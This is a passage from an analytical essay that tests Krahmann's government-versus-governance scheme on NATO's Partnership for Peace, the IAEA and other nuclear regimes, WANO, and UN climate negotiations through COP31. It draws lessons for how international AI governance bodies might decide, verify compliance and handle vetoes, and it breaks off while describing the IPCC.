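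The coding departs from Krahmann on one point by treating a vote among governments as a decision by governments, whichever organisation holds the vote. She counts international organisations as non-state actors, which would mean that states lose authority when it passes from one ministry to an assembly of 190 ministries.

### The Partnership for Peace

NATO launched the Partnership for Peace in 1994 to cooperate with non-member countries, many of which had belonged to the Warsaw Pact. Krahmann describes it as a series of bilateral arrangements with individual states, on subjects such as crisis management, civil emergency planning, air traffic management and armaments production.

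An intergovernmental organisation and the partner governments share authority over the programme, so it is *mixed* on geographical scope. It is *state-centred* on functional scope, because NATO coordinates all these subjects within one programme. It is also *state-centred* on resources. Arms companies matter for cooperation on armaments production, but governments mostly control the troops, airspace and emergency services that the other subjects require.

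The partnership is *networked* with respect to interests. Each arrangement takes account of what the individual partner government wants, and partners and NATO members share only limited obligations.

The question about norms is harder to answer. Each partner joins as a sovereign state and chooses how much to do. This respects sovereignty, a norm of government, but it is also self-government, a norm of governance. When all the participants are states, following either norm can lead to exactly the same conduct. The safest answer is *mixed*, but it is not very informative.

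Decision-making is *mixed* too. Only governments take part, but not on equal terms, because partners have no seat in the council where NATO's members decide what to offer. Implementation is *networked*, because each government carries out its own part and nobody can compel it to.

The partnership gets two state-centred answers, three mixed and two networked, which puts it about halfway between the poles. But every party to these agreements is either a government or an organisation in which governments decide, and no company or charity can sign or refuse one. The coding counts voluntary, tailored arrangements as signs of a network even when they are only between states, so a result near the middle does not show that anyone besides governments takes part in decisions.

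### Where the scheme runs into trouble

Krahmann admits that it is hard to say which dimensions must be fragmented, or how many, before an arrangement counts as governance. Seven questions with three possible answers each give 2,187 (3⁷) possible profiles, only one of which is state-centred throughout. A majority rule would not classify the Partnership for Peace, where no answer appears four times. It would also weight every dimension equally, although whether a private company holds something essential matters far more to who decides than whether one office handles two related subjects or seven. It is better to read the answers as a profile than to add them up.

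Krahmann places consensus among member governments at the government pole, but she also observes that consensus seems to be more common under governance, because governance tends to bring together small groups of like-minded actors. A consensus rule alone is therefore not enough to place a body between the two poles. Her classification of "consensus minus one" is also debatable. She counts it as governance because the members give up formal equality, but it could equally be called a step towards government, because a government that the others can overrule has lost some of its independence to a collective authority.

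An informal group of state agencies fits neither government nor governance well. In a footnote to *The Privatization of Security Governance*, Krahmann counts federal states as government because they divide authority among public agencies only. By the same reasoning, ten government laboratories that agree on a testing method count as government. However, the laboratories negotiate as equals and cannot force anyone to use the method, which are features of governance. The table covers such groups with a separate answer for agencies that act largely on their own judgement.

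Read strictly, the word "binding" in her definition also excludes the many AI bodies with only non-binding output from practising governance. It fits awkwardly with the voluntary compliance at her governance pole, although the two can go together, since a treaty may bind a state that nobody can force to obey. Krahmann does not seem to have insisted on the word. Kammel and Zyla (2013), in *Practising EU Security Governance in the Transatlantic Context*, quote another of her definitions from 2003 that refers only to "policies". It seems sensible to apply the seven questions to non-binding decisions as well, and to record separately whether a decision binds anyone.

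Ceccorulli and Lucarelli (2014), in *Security Governance*, criticise the whole concept, warning that its flexibility comes close to vagueness. They found one branch of research on states and international organisations and another on non-state actors, with little interaction between the two. This separation is a handicap for anyone studying a body in which public laboratories and companies depend on each other.

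Christou, Croft and colleagues (2010), in *European Union security governance*, call the approach "pre-theoretical". It can be used to list actors, levels and tools, but not to explain how people come to treat something as a security problem. That could matter for AI. If ministers start to describe model testing as a matter of national security, intelligence agencies may take over work from a standards agency. The answers in the table would then change, but the table would not include the reason.

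They also note that the early research focused heavily on Europe. Krahmann's whole scheme depends on the line between public and private actors, which may be much harder to draw in a country where the state owns or directs large companies.

### When a network hides a powerful state

Kammel and Zyla argue that networks are hierarchical and reproduce the power relations already present among their members. They call the result "networked hegemony" in the title of their article. They draw on followers of Antonio Gramsci, an Italian Marxist who studied how a ruling group keeps its position through consent and ideas as well as force. On this view, having many connections is itself a form of power, because a well-connected member can help to include others or shut them out.

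Their case is the European Union's foreign and security policy, which generally requires unanimity. They argue that in practice France, Britain (then still a member) and to some extent Germany dominated, because these states contributed the most and started most of the initiatives. They cite Chris Patten, a former European commissioner, who said that there was no European policy on a big issue unless all three supported it.

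Networked hegemony in this case means dominance by several states. A single state could also dominate, and Krahmann (2005), in *American Hegemony or Global Governance?*, considered that possibility for the United States after the attacks of September 2001. For example, ten testing agencies might adopt methods by consensus, while one of them pays for the secretariat, owns most of the computers and comes from the country where most developers are based. The seven questions might still yield a largely networked profile, even though the other nine agencies would rarely propose a method that the tenth disliked.

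This objection to the scheme is important, but it can go too far. If equality on paper proves hidden power, and inequality on paper proves power too, no evidence could count against the claim. To be useful, the claim has to make a prediction that could be false, for example that weak members' objections fail where strong members' objections succeed.

### Who could have stopped the decision, and did anyone try?

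A second test addresses some of these problems by examining a single decision rather than a whole institution. The analyst lists everyone who could have prevented the decision, including members with a formal veto, ministers who could have told their officials to stop, funders who could have withdrawn the money, and companies that could have withheld something the others needed. The analyst then looks for an actual attempt to block the decision and examines what happened next. The decision was state-centred if only governments could have stopped it, however informal the meeting, and at least partly networked if a private actor could have stopped it too.

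The test works equally well for non-binding decisions, since parties can block a guideline as well as a treaty. It also gives a clearer result for the Partnership for Peace. Only a NATO member, by objecting, or the partner, by declining to sign, could have blocked an agreement with that partner.

The 2011 war in Libya shows why both halves of the question matter. In March the UN Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect Libyan civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces. Germany, Russia and China all abstained, but only Russia and China, as permanent members, could have vetoed the resolution.

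In the EU, a smaller state did block a decision. Kammel and Zyla recount that EU military officials drew up a concept for an operation in Libya, and that Sweden opposed it in the Foreign Affairs Council on 12 April. The members could not agree on the concept, the operational plan or the operation itself. Sweden's position mattered all the more because it had troops that the plan might need, as well as a vote. It led one of the two EU battle groups on standby, whose deployment the members were discussing.

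Sweden did not stop the whole intervention, because France, Britain, Denmark, Canada and the United States took military action outside the EU. Kammel and Zyla conclude from Libya that powerful member states remained in control. The failed EU operation is weak evidence for this, since members' equal right to refuse proved real. Their conclusion is more convincing about the choice between institutions. France and Britain could act without the EU because they had their own armed forces and allies, and few other members could have done the same.

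It therefore helps to check whether those who lost the argument in one body got what they wanted in another, and to compare what happens when different members object. If the group of ten agencies drops a method whenever the richest agency objects, but keeps it when any other agency objects, its consensus rule does not describe how it decides.

Often the record will contain no attempt to block anything. Everyone may have agreed, or the drafters may have known which clause a powerful government or company would reject and left it out before the meeting. In such cases early drafts are more useful than the minutes, because a clause that disappeared between two versions shows where somebody expected resistance, and sometimes from whom.

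## Are nuclear institutions as state-centred as they are taken to be?

Governments mostly run the nuclear institutions that deal with weapons, but in reactor safety the companies that operate the plants do much of the checking themselves. People who use nuclear institutions as a model for AI usually assume that governments run them. The nuclear record is also long enough to include many attempts to block a decision, so one can often see who was able to block which decisions.

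### How the International Atomic Energy Agency decides

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert it to military purposes. It checks this through *safeguards*, a system of accounts and inspections that tracks nuclear material. Most countries accept safeguards because of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which recognises five nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must each conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

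Under the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, every member has one vote in the General Conference. A simple majority of those present and voting decides most questions, but financial decisions, the suspension of a member and amendments to the Statute require a two-thirds majority. An amendment binds every member once two-thirds of them have also ratified it. A government that objects can leave the agency but cannot block the amendment, whereas any single party to the Council of Europe's AI treaty could block a change to that treaty.

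The Conference can discuss anything within the Statute and make recommendations, but a 35-seat Board of Governors runs the agency. The outgoing Board picks the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight world regions has no country among the ten, the Board adds that region's most advanced member. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, count 13 seats filled this way, so three regions have no country in the top ten. The Conference elects the other 22 members for two years under regional quotas. In practice the United States is always on the Board, while a small country may wait years for a seat.

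Once on the Board, each government has one vote and none has a veto. The budget needs a two-thirds majority, and almost everything else needs a simple majority of those present and voting. The Statute thus favours advanced countries when it allocates seats but gives their votes no extra weight.

The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the Conference's approval, and controls how he does the job. According to Wasil and colleagues, a candidate needs a two-thirds majority of the Board. The Statute doesn't set this threshold, but it lets the Board decide by simple majority which other questions require a two-thirds majority.

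The Director General of the IAEA and his staff are forbidden to take instructions from any government. In early 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, which contradicted the American case for war. Two years later the United States opposed a third term for him but gave up after finding too little support, and the Board reappointed him. The agency's most powerful member could not remove an official who had embarrassed it, but his finding had not prevented the invasion.

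Inspectors have a right of access "at all times to all places and data" that safeguards require them to check. The inspected state may send officials along, provided they do not delay the inspectors. Each country's safeguards agreement sets the details, and inspectors cannot force their way in. If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. On paper, the next steps look almost automatic, because Article XII.C of the Statute says that the Board "shall" call on the state to put right any breach it finds, and "shall" report the breach to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

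### Iran, from the inspectors to the Security Council

The first public evidence against Iran came from neither the agency nor a government. In 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, exposed secret nuclear work, and IAEA inspections then found violations, as Wasil and colleagues recount. (Some analysts suspect that a foreign intelligence service gave the exiles their information.)

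Britain, France and Germany tried to negotiate a solution, but the talks made little progress and Iran resumed enrichment-related work in August 2005, according to Security Council Report (2006), a research organisation that follows the Council. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the same machines can make reactor fuel or, with more work, material for a bomb.

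On 24 September 2005 the IAEA Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance but did not report the finding to the Security Council. The American delegation later explained, in *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (Iran Watch, 2006), that governments had put off the report in September and again in November to give Iran another chance. So the Board treated the rule that it "shall" report non-compliance as leaving the timing to its members.

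The Board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council on 4 February 2006, by 27 votes to 3 with 5 abstentions. The tally in Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2006) shows that only Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against. Russia and China voted in favour, although both had abstained in September, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*. The German broadcaster DW reported that the resolution still delayed any UN action for at least a month to leave time for diplomacy.

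The Security Council then ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and, when Iran did not comply, adopted a series of sanctions. Iran kept installing enrichment machines for years. In 2015 it accepted strict limits and more inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the Council, because the United States and the European Union had imposed their own sanctions on Iran's oil and banks, which probably hurt more. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran kept complying at first, then gradually stopped.

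On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material at several sites. The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions. China, Russia and Burkina Faso opposed the text, and Paraguay and Venezuela did not vote, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Nineteen is just over half of the Board, but abstentions do not count as votes under usual UN practice, so 12 of the 22 votes cast would have been enough to pass the resolution.

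Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in by striking nuclear sites. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency. In November 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3 to demand full compliance and information about the uranium stockpile. Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections would resume, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* describes. A further resolution in June 2026 received two more votes, but it did not get the inspectors access.

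The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after its finding. This time 23 members voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained. Diplomats told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that one member did not vote because it was behind with its contributions.

The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged that the Council was unlikely to act, because Russia and China could veto any measure. Eight days after the Board's vote, they vetoed an American draft to extend UN monitoring of the sanctions on Iran, although it had 11 votes in favour (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). They could not stop the Council from meeting on the subject on 27 October, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. The vote to hold the meeting was 11 to 2,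 with two abstentions, according to the Iranian newspaper Kayhan's *نشست شورای امنیت سازمان ملل در پی ارجاع پرونده ایران از آژانس* (2026).

The United States has announced that it will promote a monitoring panel outside the UN Security Council, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). This is the forum shopping one would expect in a regime complex, but the panel will have little influence on countries that reject the sanctions.

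None of this has restored the inspections. In November 2026 the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Before the strikes, it had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent; a bomb needs roughly 90 per cent. Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while Iran faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). On 19 November, inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

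The Board had a comfortable majority in both 2006 and 2026. The main difference was that Russia and China supported the 2006 report and opposed the 2026 one. They can lose every vote in Vienna with little harm to their interests as long as they can block the consequences in New York. Drezner's account of great powers explains this well, but it explains Iran's conduct less well. Iran is much weaker, yet it has kept the inspectors out by refusing them entry, even after two stronger states bombed it. Exiles and inspectors influenced what governments knew, but no private actor could have stopped any of the votes.

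### Consensus with and without pressure

The members of the NPT meet every five years to review how the treaty is working. Under their rules of procedure, they must seek consensus on matters of substance but can decide by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach it. They have never used such a vote to adopt a final document. Consensus is therefore more a habit than a legal requirement, and it makes sense because the nuclear-armed states would be unlikely to follow a disarmament text they had voted against.

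In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected the final document of the Non-Proliferation Treaty review over a planned conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia alone rejected a text that dealt with Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russian forces had occupied. The treaty stayed in force both times, but the other members could not adopt a common statement about it.

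Governments may accept a consensus decision they do not favour when they could be outvoted. In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide how long to extend it, and the treaty allowed them to decide by majority. Canada gathered more than 100 co-sponsors for an indefinite extension. Governments that preferred a shorter extension knew they would lose a vote, so they let the decision pass without one.

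The Nuclear Suppliers Group cannot settle disagreements by vote. Its 48 governments coordinate their rules on nuclear exports through non-binding guidelines, which each applies through its own licensing law. Supplier countries set up the group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Since 1992 the guidelines have generally barred the sale of reactors and fuel to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless it accepts safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. India, which never joined the NPT, does not accept safeguards on all its facilities.

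In 2008 the United States asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from its export rules. Several governments, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, wanted conditions, such as an end to nuclear trade if India tested another weapon. After a first meeting failed in August, the United States revised its draft and lobbied the reluctant governments at the highest level. On 5 September India's foreign minister publicly restated India's voluntary moratorium on testing, and the group adopted the waiver by consensus the next day. The objectors had obtained a statement from India, but not a provision that would automatically end trade after a test.

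Any one of them could have blocked the waiver, but they presumably decided that doing so would do too much damage to their relations with Washington and New Delhi. When India sought full membership in 2016, again with American support, China objected and India did not get in. The power to block therefore helped a large objector but not several small ones. The comparison is imperfect, since membership is a bigger step than an exemption and China was not the only government with doubts.

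The guidelines do seem to have influenced behaviour. A French company agreed to supply uranium to India within months of the waiver, which suggests that the old rule had been preventing sales that suppliers wanted to make.

Wasil and colleagues describe a similar problem in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group that lists arms and sensitive technologies for export control. It decides everything by consensus and has no procedure for expelling a member. Russia has obstructed updates to the lists since it invaded Ukraine. Other governments have responded with their own controls outside the arrangement, which can still protect their technology but don't give them a common list.

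### Stopping ships without a treaty

In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen. The United States let the ship continue because no law allowed anyone to seize the cargo. In 2003, partly in response, the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative. More than 100 governments have endorsed its non-binding principles, and about 20 of them plan exercises and discuss operations but do not vote. Each government decides case by case whether to search a ship under its own law.

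Private companies own most of the ships, but the consent that matters for a boarding comes from the state whose flag the ship flies. The United States has therefore signed boarding agreements with Liberia, Panama and other countries with large registers, and some of these agreements provide for an answer within hours. An American company manages Liberia's register, so even this limited state authority depends on a private firm for paperwork, but the company cannot refuse a boarding on Liberia's behalf.

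There is little evidence that the Proliferation Security Initiative changed anything, partly because governments keep interceptions secret. American officials often cited the *BBC China*, a ship that Germany and Italy diverted in October 2003 with enrichment equipment for Libya on board. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. But Wade Boese reported in *Arms Control Today* in 2005 that a former senior American official had described the operation as separate from the initiative. The same countries might well have stopped the ship without it. In any case, only governments can carry out or refuse an interception.

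### Who checks the reactors?

The 1986 Chernobyl accident in Soviet Ukraine spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Governments' responses included the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety. Every three years, each party writes a report on its own plants, the other parties send written questions, and officials discuss the answers in closed group meetings. The convention has no penalties and relies on regulators not wanting to look careless in front of their colleagues.

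After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed an amendment to the convention that would have required safety improvements at existing plants as well as new ones. The United States and several other countries with many old reactors opposed it. A 2015 conference could have adopted the amendment by a two-thirds vote, but governments instead adopted a non-binding declaration by consensus. This is close to what Verdier would predict, since the rule would have imposed large costs on some countries' plants. Many countries did improve old reactors after Fukushima, but national regulators were already ordering such work, so it is hard to credit the convention for it.

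Nuclear plant operators founded their own organisation, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in Moscow in 1989, after Chernobyl persuaded them that an accident at one company's plant could ruin the industry everywhere. The members elect the leadership, and governments have no vote, although many operators are state-owned. Engineers from other plants visit a member's plant for about two weeks, watch the staff at work and tell the management what to improve. WANO does not publish the results, which makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes but prevents outsiders from checking whether the managers corrected them.

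Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble at a reactor, fell by more than half worldwide during the 1990s. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) probably contributed, but so did better equipment and stricter regulators. The owner of the Fukushima plant was a WANO member, and the association's peer reviews did not prevent the 2011 disaster. Later that year, the members agreed to hold reviews more often, about every four years, and to examine preparations for severe accidents.

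The best evidence that peer review works comes from its American predecessor, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which utilities founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) describes how the institute repeatedly warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management, without much success. In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after discovering that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then put strong pressure on the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. The industry's criticism helped remove them, but only after a government agency had used its legal power. Scharpf's shadow of hierarchy fits this case better than pure self-regulation does.

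### What carries over to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most of these also stress how much AI differs from nuclear technology. Three of the differences matter most for who decides.

Private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on. An inspection agreement between governments would therefore need the cooperation of the companies that hold the models, the computers and most of the expertise. The contrast is weaker for nuclear power than for nuclear weapons. In the United States, private utilities own many reactors, but the law requires them to admit government inspectors. A state that is willing to legislate can therefore inspect private facilities, though the owners still have a say in how much it learns. A government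 can also side with the owners. Wasil and colleagues cite concerns about proprietary information as a reason the United States rejected a plan to verify the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001.

Verification is also harder for AI than for nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh uranium and detect its radiation, whereas software is easy to copy and can change quickly. Hatz found some disagreement about how serious this problem is. Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that it might be manageable if inspectors focused on the advanced chips that train AI models and governments prepared the methods in advance. Girish Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on chips, but note that chips give off no radiation and that controlling hardware may no longer help much once someone releases a model's weights.

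The record of other treaties supports the emphasis on verification. According to Wasil and colleagues, the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme with more than 50,000 employees while it belonged to a convention with no inspections. The outside world learned about it from defectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, allows a member to demand an inspection of another at short notice. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it, so an accused state needs 31 votes to block it. A few friendly governments therefore cannot protect a violator, at least until the case reaches the Security Council.

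Finally, governments and experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Some works in Hatz's review contrast this with the shared alarm after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima in 1945. The contrast is real, but the alarm did not produce agreement in 1946, when the United States proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because it would have preserved the American lead. The NPT came more than two decades after Hiroshima. Hatz cites the argument that it became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in keeping other states from getting nuclear weapons. If that is right, agreement on the danger is not enough, and the leading states also have to think that a particular restriction suits them.

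Hatz argues that a nuclear arrangement can be instructive even if it would fail for AI, and that old proposals for international control show that governments once took very ambitious ideas seriously. Hatz also warns that nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can know how it would have gone under different institutions.

### The IAEA and WANO on the seven dimensions

The table applies the questions adapted from Krahmann to the two bodies as they stand in late 2026.

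| Dimension | IAEA | WANO |
|---|---|---|
| Geographical scope | Mixed: governments share authority with the agency | Networked: operators organise across borders alongside national regulators |
| Functional scope | Mixed: safeguards, safety standards and technical aid, but not export controls or sanctions | Networked: operating safety only |
| Resources | State-centred: governments fund the agency and can order operators to open their plants | Networked: private and state-owned operators pool staff and experience |
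| Interests | Mixed: safeguards bind members that have accepted them, but much else is optional | Mixed: members must accept reviews, but each decides what to do about them |
| Norms | State-centred: the Statute appeals to sovereign equality | Networked: the industry supervises itself |
| Decision-making | Mixed: only governments vote, but advanced countries have reserved seats | Networked: operators decide together and cannot command one another |
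| Implementation | Mixed: legal duties, but no means of forcing entry | Networked: each operator makes its own improvements |

The IAEA gets only two state-centred answers, although governments hold every vote. Most of its mixed answers reflect limits on the agency's authority over states. The blocking test gives a clearer result, as it did for the Partnership for Peace. Governments could have stopped the reports on Iran by voting against them, and Russia and China could stop the Security Council from acting on the second, but a company that owned a reactor could have done neither.

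Some of the answers for WANO depend on where the line between public and private is drawn. In France, Russia and China the state owns the main operators, so a government could influence WANO through its own company without taking a seat. Still, the operators could drop a review method they all disliked, even if their governments wanted to keep it. A government that insisted on the method would have to write it into national law and send its own inspectors.

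## How do climate institutions decide without an agreed voting rule?

Unlike members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, climate negotiators cannot vote when they fail to reach consensus. Their main treaty, the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), has nearly 200 members, called parties, which meet every year as the Conference of the Parties (COP). The thirty-first meeting, COP31, took place in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026.

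### The voting rule that nobody adopted

The convention required the first conference, in Berlin in 1995, to adopt rules of procedure by consensus. UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996) contains two alternatives for draft rule 42, on voting. Under the first, parties would try to reach consensus and, "as a last resort", decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Under the second, all substantive decisions would need consensus except financial ones, which could pass by a two-thirds majority.

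Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, traces the deadlock over the voting rule mainly to oil exporters, especially Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, which wanted to be able to block a stronger treaty. Some rich countries made it worse by insisting on consensus for financial decisions that developing countries wanted to put to a vote. The parties have applied all the other draft rules since 1995, and they decide by consensus because they could not agree on another way to decide.

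American lobbyists with links to fossil fuel and car companies advised the oil exporters. They openly passed notes to the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations during meetings, until the chair barred anyone without a government badge from the floor. Under the draft rules, observers may take part but not vote, so the lobbyists needed a government to object for them.

The convention itself allows a three-quarters majority to amend it. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed using this rule to introduce voting. Governments would have had to ratify the amendment individually, so votes might have bound only some parties, and the proposal never attracted enough support. *The COP we need* (Goodfellow 2026) notes that the parties postponed the proposal again on 9 November 2026.

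### Whose objection counts?

The parties have never defined consensus, so the president of the conference has some freedom to decide what counts as an objection. In Copenhagen in 2009, six countries opposed a deal that a small group of leaders had negotiated, and the conference could not adopt it. The Cancún Agreements included much of the same content a year later, and only Bolivia objected, because it thought the planned emission cuts were far too weak.

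Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican president of the Cancún conference, declared that "consensus does not mean unanimity" and adopted the agreements over Bolivia's objection. Bolivia could probably have appealed her ruling, but under the draft rules a ruling stands unless a majority votes to overturn it, and almost every other country wanted the agreements.

Larger countries have generally been better able to block or change decisions. In 2018 Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States refused to "welcome" a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming, and the conference did not adopt the text. In 2021 China, India and South Africa objected to a "phaseout" of coal, and the conference changed it to "phase down" at the last minute. Russia was less successful in 2012, when the president of the Doha conference ignored its request to speak and adopted an amendment to the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate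 treaty. Russia responded by demanding a review of how the parties take decisions, and the dispute paralysed one of the convention's two permanent negotiating bodies for a whole session in 2013.

A president can probably overrule a country if the agreement will work without it and the country cannot do much damage afterwards. This fits Drezner's argument about great powers, but a few cases can't rule out other explanations, such as how tired the delegates were or how bold the president was.

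### Belém and Antalya

At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, more than 80 countries wanted a "roadmap" for moving away from fossil fuels. Oil exporters and several other governments refused. The Brazilian presidency left the roadmap out of the main text, the Global Mutirão decision, and promised to write a voluntary one itself. The conference adopted the decision, which includes a call to triple finance for adaptation to climate change by 2035, by consensus. Colombia and others then protested that the conference president had adopted some other decisions without noticing their requests to speak. He suspended the session, apologised and let the decisions stand.

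COP31 in Antalya ended without a main text. The first draft called for "accelerated action to phase out fossil fuels", but the phrase disappeared within days, according to CBS News' *U.N. COP31 climate conference ends with no agreement after fossil fuel debate*. Goodfellow's *The COP We Need #7* (2026) reports that Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations, later said the EU had insisted on fossil fuel wording while Saudi Arabia had said "these words must be out". The final version of the draft referred to an earlier decision on fossil fuels but didn't mention fossil fuels by name.

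On 22 November the EU, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize rejected that version, and Murat Kurum, the Turkish president of the conference, declared that the parties had not adopted it (his words were reported in Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale*). Saudi Arabia's veto during the drafting and the EU's veto in the closing session both succeeded, so someone who read only the final record would blame the EU alone.

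Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU. They write for the Third World Network, which is often critical of rich countries, and rely partly on unnamed sources. By their account, the EU claimed that 130 countries wanted the pact to include the fossil fuel roadmap, but the groups that did not support this had more than 100 members. The two figures cannot both be right, because together they exceed the number of parties. A vote would have settled the matter, though it might have been very close, since 130 is almost exactly two-thirds of the parties.

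The conference reached other agreements despite the failure of the pact. Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* lists agreements to place the Adaptation Fund fully under the Paris Agreement and to extend a programme on workers and communities affected by the energy transition. The Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian think tank, reports in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) that Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to a decision on cutting emissions. Under rule 16, unfinished items go automatically onto the next conference's agenda. The parties had to use this rule for several subjects in Antalya, including how to take decisions.

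Presidents also influence what the parties discuss. If the parties disagree about an agenda item, the president may leave it off the proposed agenda or move it to the next session, according to the UNFCCC's guide for presiding officers (2017). Down To Earth's *COP31 adopts climate finance work programme* describes how the presidency in Antalya got its agenda adopted by including a finance programme that the EU opposed and leaving out two items that African governments wanted.

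Panama has demanded simple-majority voting when consensus fails. In National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*, Bowen sympathised but pointed out that "you also need consensus to change consensus". The governments that gain most from the present rule can therefore use it to block reform. The European Commission plans to propose reforms, while the Arab Group insists on consensus, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *Efter Cop31*.

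### The Paris Agreement: each state writes its own pledge

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets for rich countries through negotiation. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew before anyone could hold it to its target. The Paris Agreement of 2015 avoids this problem by letting each government set its own target, called a nationally determined contribution. Every five years each party must submit a new target, which should go further than the last and which no other party can amend or veto.

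The Paris Agreement legally requires parties to submit a pledge, pursue measures towards it and report on progress. A party that misses its target breaks no rule, and the compliance committee cannot punish anyone. These limits were a condition of American membership. Just before the conference adopted the agreement, American lawyers noticed that the text said rich countries "shall" set economy-wide targets. A binding target would probably have needed the approval of the US Senate, which the government did not expect to get. A secretariat official read out a list of minor corrections, including a change from "shall" to "should", and the conference adopted the agreement minutes later. According to Depledge, the conference president did not acknowledge Nicaragua's request to speak.

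UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), the first draft of the Antalya pact, reports that 163 parties had submitted their new pledges by 9 November 2026. About thirty had not, although the pledges were due in February 2025. The draft projects warming of around 2.6°C if governments fully carry out their plans, compared with more than 4°C in some projections from before the agreement. Solar panels and batteries also became much cheaper in those years, so the agreement accounts for only part of the difference.

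The pledges are an example of parallel voluntary adoption, and they are much less exposed to a veto than the conference is. Saudi Arabia can block a sentence about fossil fuels in a COP decision, but not in Denmark's pledge. The weakness is that other countries have no say over Saudi Arabia's pledge.

### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its own rules

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The parties can set an earlier deadline or a deeper cut for a chemical already on its lists through an "adjustment". They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The adjustment normally binds every party six months after formal notice, without ratification, including those that voted against it. Adding a new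 chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it.

Panels of experts advise the parties on the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its cost. The technology panel has included many engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals, because they know which substitutes work. In 1987 governments agreed only to halve the use of CFCs, the main gases in refrigerators and spray cans at the time. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996.

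The parties have never needed to vote on an adjustment. The possibility of a vote may have helped, as it did when governments extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995. But the ozone problem was also easier. Only a few companies made most of the chemicals and they had substitutes to sell, and a fund paid developing countries' extra costs. A powerful state could still get special treatment. American farmers wanted to keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide, after the 2005 deadline, and in 2004 the parties granted the United States most of the exemptions it requested.

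### How the IPCC settles its text

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, assesses published research for its 195 member governments. Governments approve the outline of each report and elect the bureau of scientists, which chooses the authors from candidates nominated by governments and observer organisations. The panel does not pay the authors, who write long chapters, revise them after comments from other experts and from governments, and draft a short *summary for policymakers*.

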